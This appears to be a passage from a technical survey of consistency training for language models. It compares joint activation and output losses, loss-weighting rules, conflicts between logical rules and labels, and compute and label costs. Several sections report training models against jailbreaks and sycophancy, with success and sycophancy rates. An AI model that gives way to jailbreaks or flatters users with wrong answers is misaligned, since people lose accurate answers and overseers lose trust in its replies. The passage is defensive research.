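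Pseudo-labels can still bring out knowledge that a model already has. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion dataset, the majority answers had an F1 of 37.8 on the validation questions, but the trained model reached 70.3 on the test questions. Scattered errors in the pseudo-labels may partly cancel out during training. True labels also had some influence, because Hejabi and colleagues used F1 on labelled validation questions to choose which version of the trained model to keep.

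### Joint losses on activations and outputs

Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to resist jailbreaks using ACT's loss on activations and BCT's loss on outputs together. The figures below are percentages, averaged over two test sets for each measure.

| Training | Jailbreaks succeed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1 | 88.3 |
| BCT | 5.7 | 75.5 |
| ACT and BCT | 6.6 | 75.7 |

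The joint run performed about as well as BCT alone, and the confidence intervals for the two jailbreak figures overlap. Irpan and colleagues kept the weights that had worked for each loss separately, 1 for BCT and 0.0001 for ACT, and they suspect that BCT's gradient dominated as a result. If so, the run shows little about whether the two losses can help each other. The run also doesn't test factual grounding, because neither loss contains outside facts.

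Gautam and colleagues tried two other ways to combine losses against sycophancy. Interleaved training alternates between the losses from batch to batch, and chained training finishes with one loss before starting the other. For each of three models, they combined the two best methods. These were always losses on internal states, so they never combined an internal loss with an output loss.

On the main tests, the combined runs matched the better single method but rarely beat it. They had little room to improve because a single method had already removed nearly all of the effect. The separate sycophancy test from Anthropic left much more room, and eight of the nine combined runs scored worse on it than both component methods. For Qwen3-4B, the sycophancy rate was 74% with ACT, 80% with MLP consistency training and 82% with the two interleaved.

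Gautam and colleagues conclude that the objectives interfere with each other. Another likely reason for the lack of improvement is that the model learned similar corrections from each loss, so adding a second one helped little. Gautam and colleagues suggest studying a joint loss on representations and outputs.

### Choosing the weights

Equal weights do not give two loss terms equal influence. Suppose B should be true, and we train its readout b towards 1 with either cross-entropy or the squared penalty (1 − b)². The table gives the slope of each loss with respect to the probe's score before the sigmoid.

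| Readout for B | Cross-entropy slope | Squared-penalty slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 2 |
| 0.20 | −0.80 | −0.26 | 3 |
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.02 | 51 |

The squared penalty has almost no effect when the readout is confidently wrong, which is when a correction matters most. A value of α that works for undecided readouts would therefore be far too small for confident errors. Semantic loss avoids this problem because it reduces to −ln b, the same as cross-entropy, when A is fixed as true.

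Mi and colleagues adjust the logical term's weight, α, during training. For each batch, they set α to the length of the cross-entropy gradient divided by the length of the logical gradient, both measured at the detector's last layer. If the lengths are 0.5 and 0.02, α is 25, and the two terms then influence that layer equally. This rule avoids a search for a good weight, but it also amplifies the logical term when the two detectors already nearly agree. It doesn't change the gradients' directions, so if they are exactly opposite, the equalized gradients cancel and the last layer stops learning.

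Hejabi and colleagues instead set the weights by hand for each dataset. The weight on agreement within the reference group ranged from 0.01 to 1, so a value that suits one dataset may not suit another.

Changing the weights cannot remove a real conflict between a rule and the facts. Suppose "A penguin is a bird" is labeled "true", "A penguin can fly" is labeled "false", and the rules include "A bird can fly". If these are the only terms and α = β = 1, the loss is lowest when the readouts are 0.68 for the first statement and 0.32 for the second. At α = 5, the faulty rule moves them to 0.55 and 0.45, close to 0.5, even though both labels are correct.

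Replacing p(A) with the label's value, which helped in the bat example, makes the second readout worse here. The readout for "A penguin is a bird" can then approach 1, but the readout for "A penguin can fly" rises to 0.5 at α = 1 and higher for larger α. Researchers can find such conflicts before training by checking the rules against the labels. They cannot find exceptions this way among unlabelled statements, whose truth the rules are meant to determine.

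Different kinds of consistency can conflict too. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B against sycophancy with MLP consistency, its average frustration score after repeated rejections rose from 4.5 to 5.9 out of 10. Training for one kind of consistency can also improve another. BCT on jailbreak prompts reduced the effect of a user's suggestion to 42% of its original size.

### What the combination costs

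Every negation, rule and paraphrase adds texts for the model to process. Hejabi and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models for about 3 to 23 hours per dataset, even though they trained only small adapters. Training fewer layers may save computation but can weaken the result. When Irpan and colleagues updated only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers with ACT, the model avoided sycophancy on 60% of questions, compared with 64% when they updated all layers.

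The combination also needs labels beyond those in L_fact. Researchers use labelled validation data to choose weights, layers and stopping points, even for methods that train without labels. LaaB requires labels for all its training answers, plus a validation set to choose each detector's layer.

Lost sensitivity to relevant details is the hardest side effect to measure. Irpan and colleagues found only small effects on how well models followed instructions, but they warn that their tests were not exhaustive and that attention to detail may have suffered more. In their sycophancy training, the user always preferred a wrong answer, so ignoring the user never led to a mistake. A real user may be right, or may point out a misprint in the question. If training included labelled examples in which the added text should change the answer, the factual term could penalise a model for ignoring that text.
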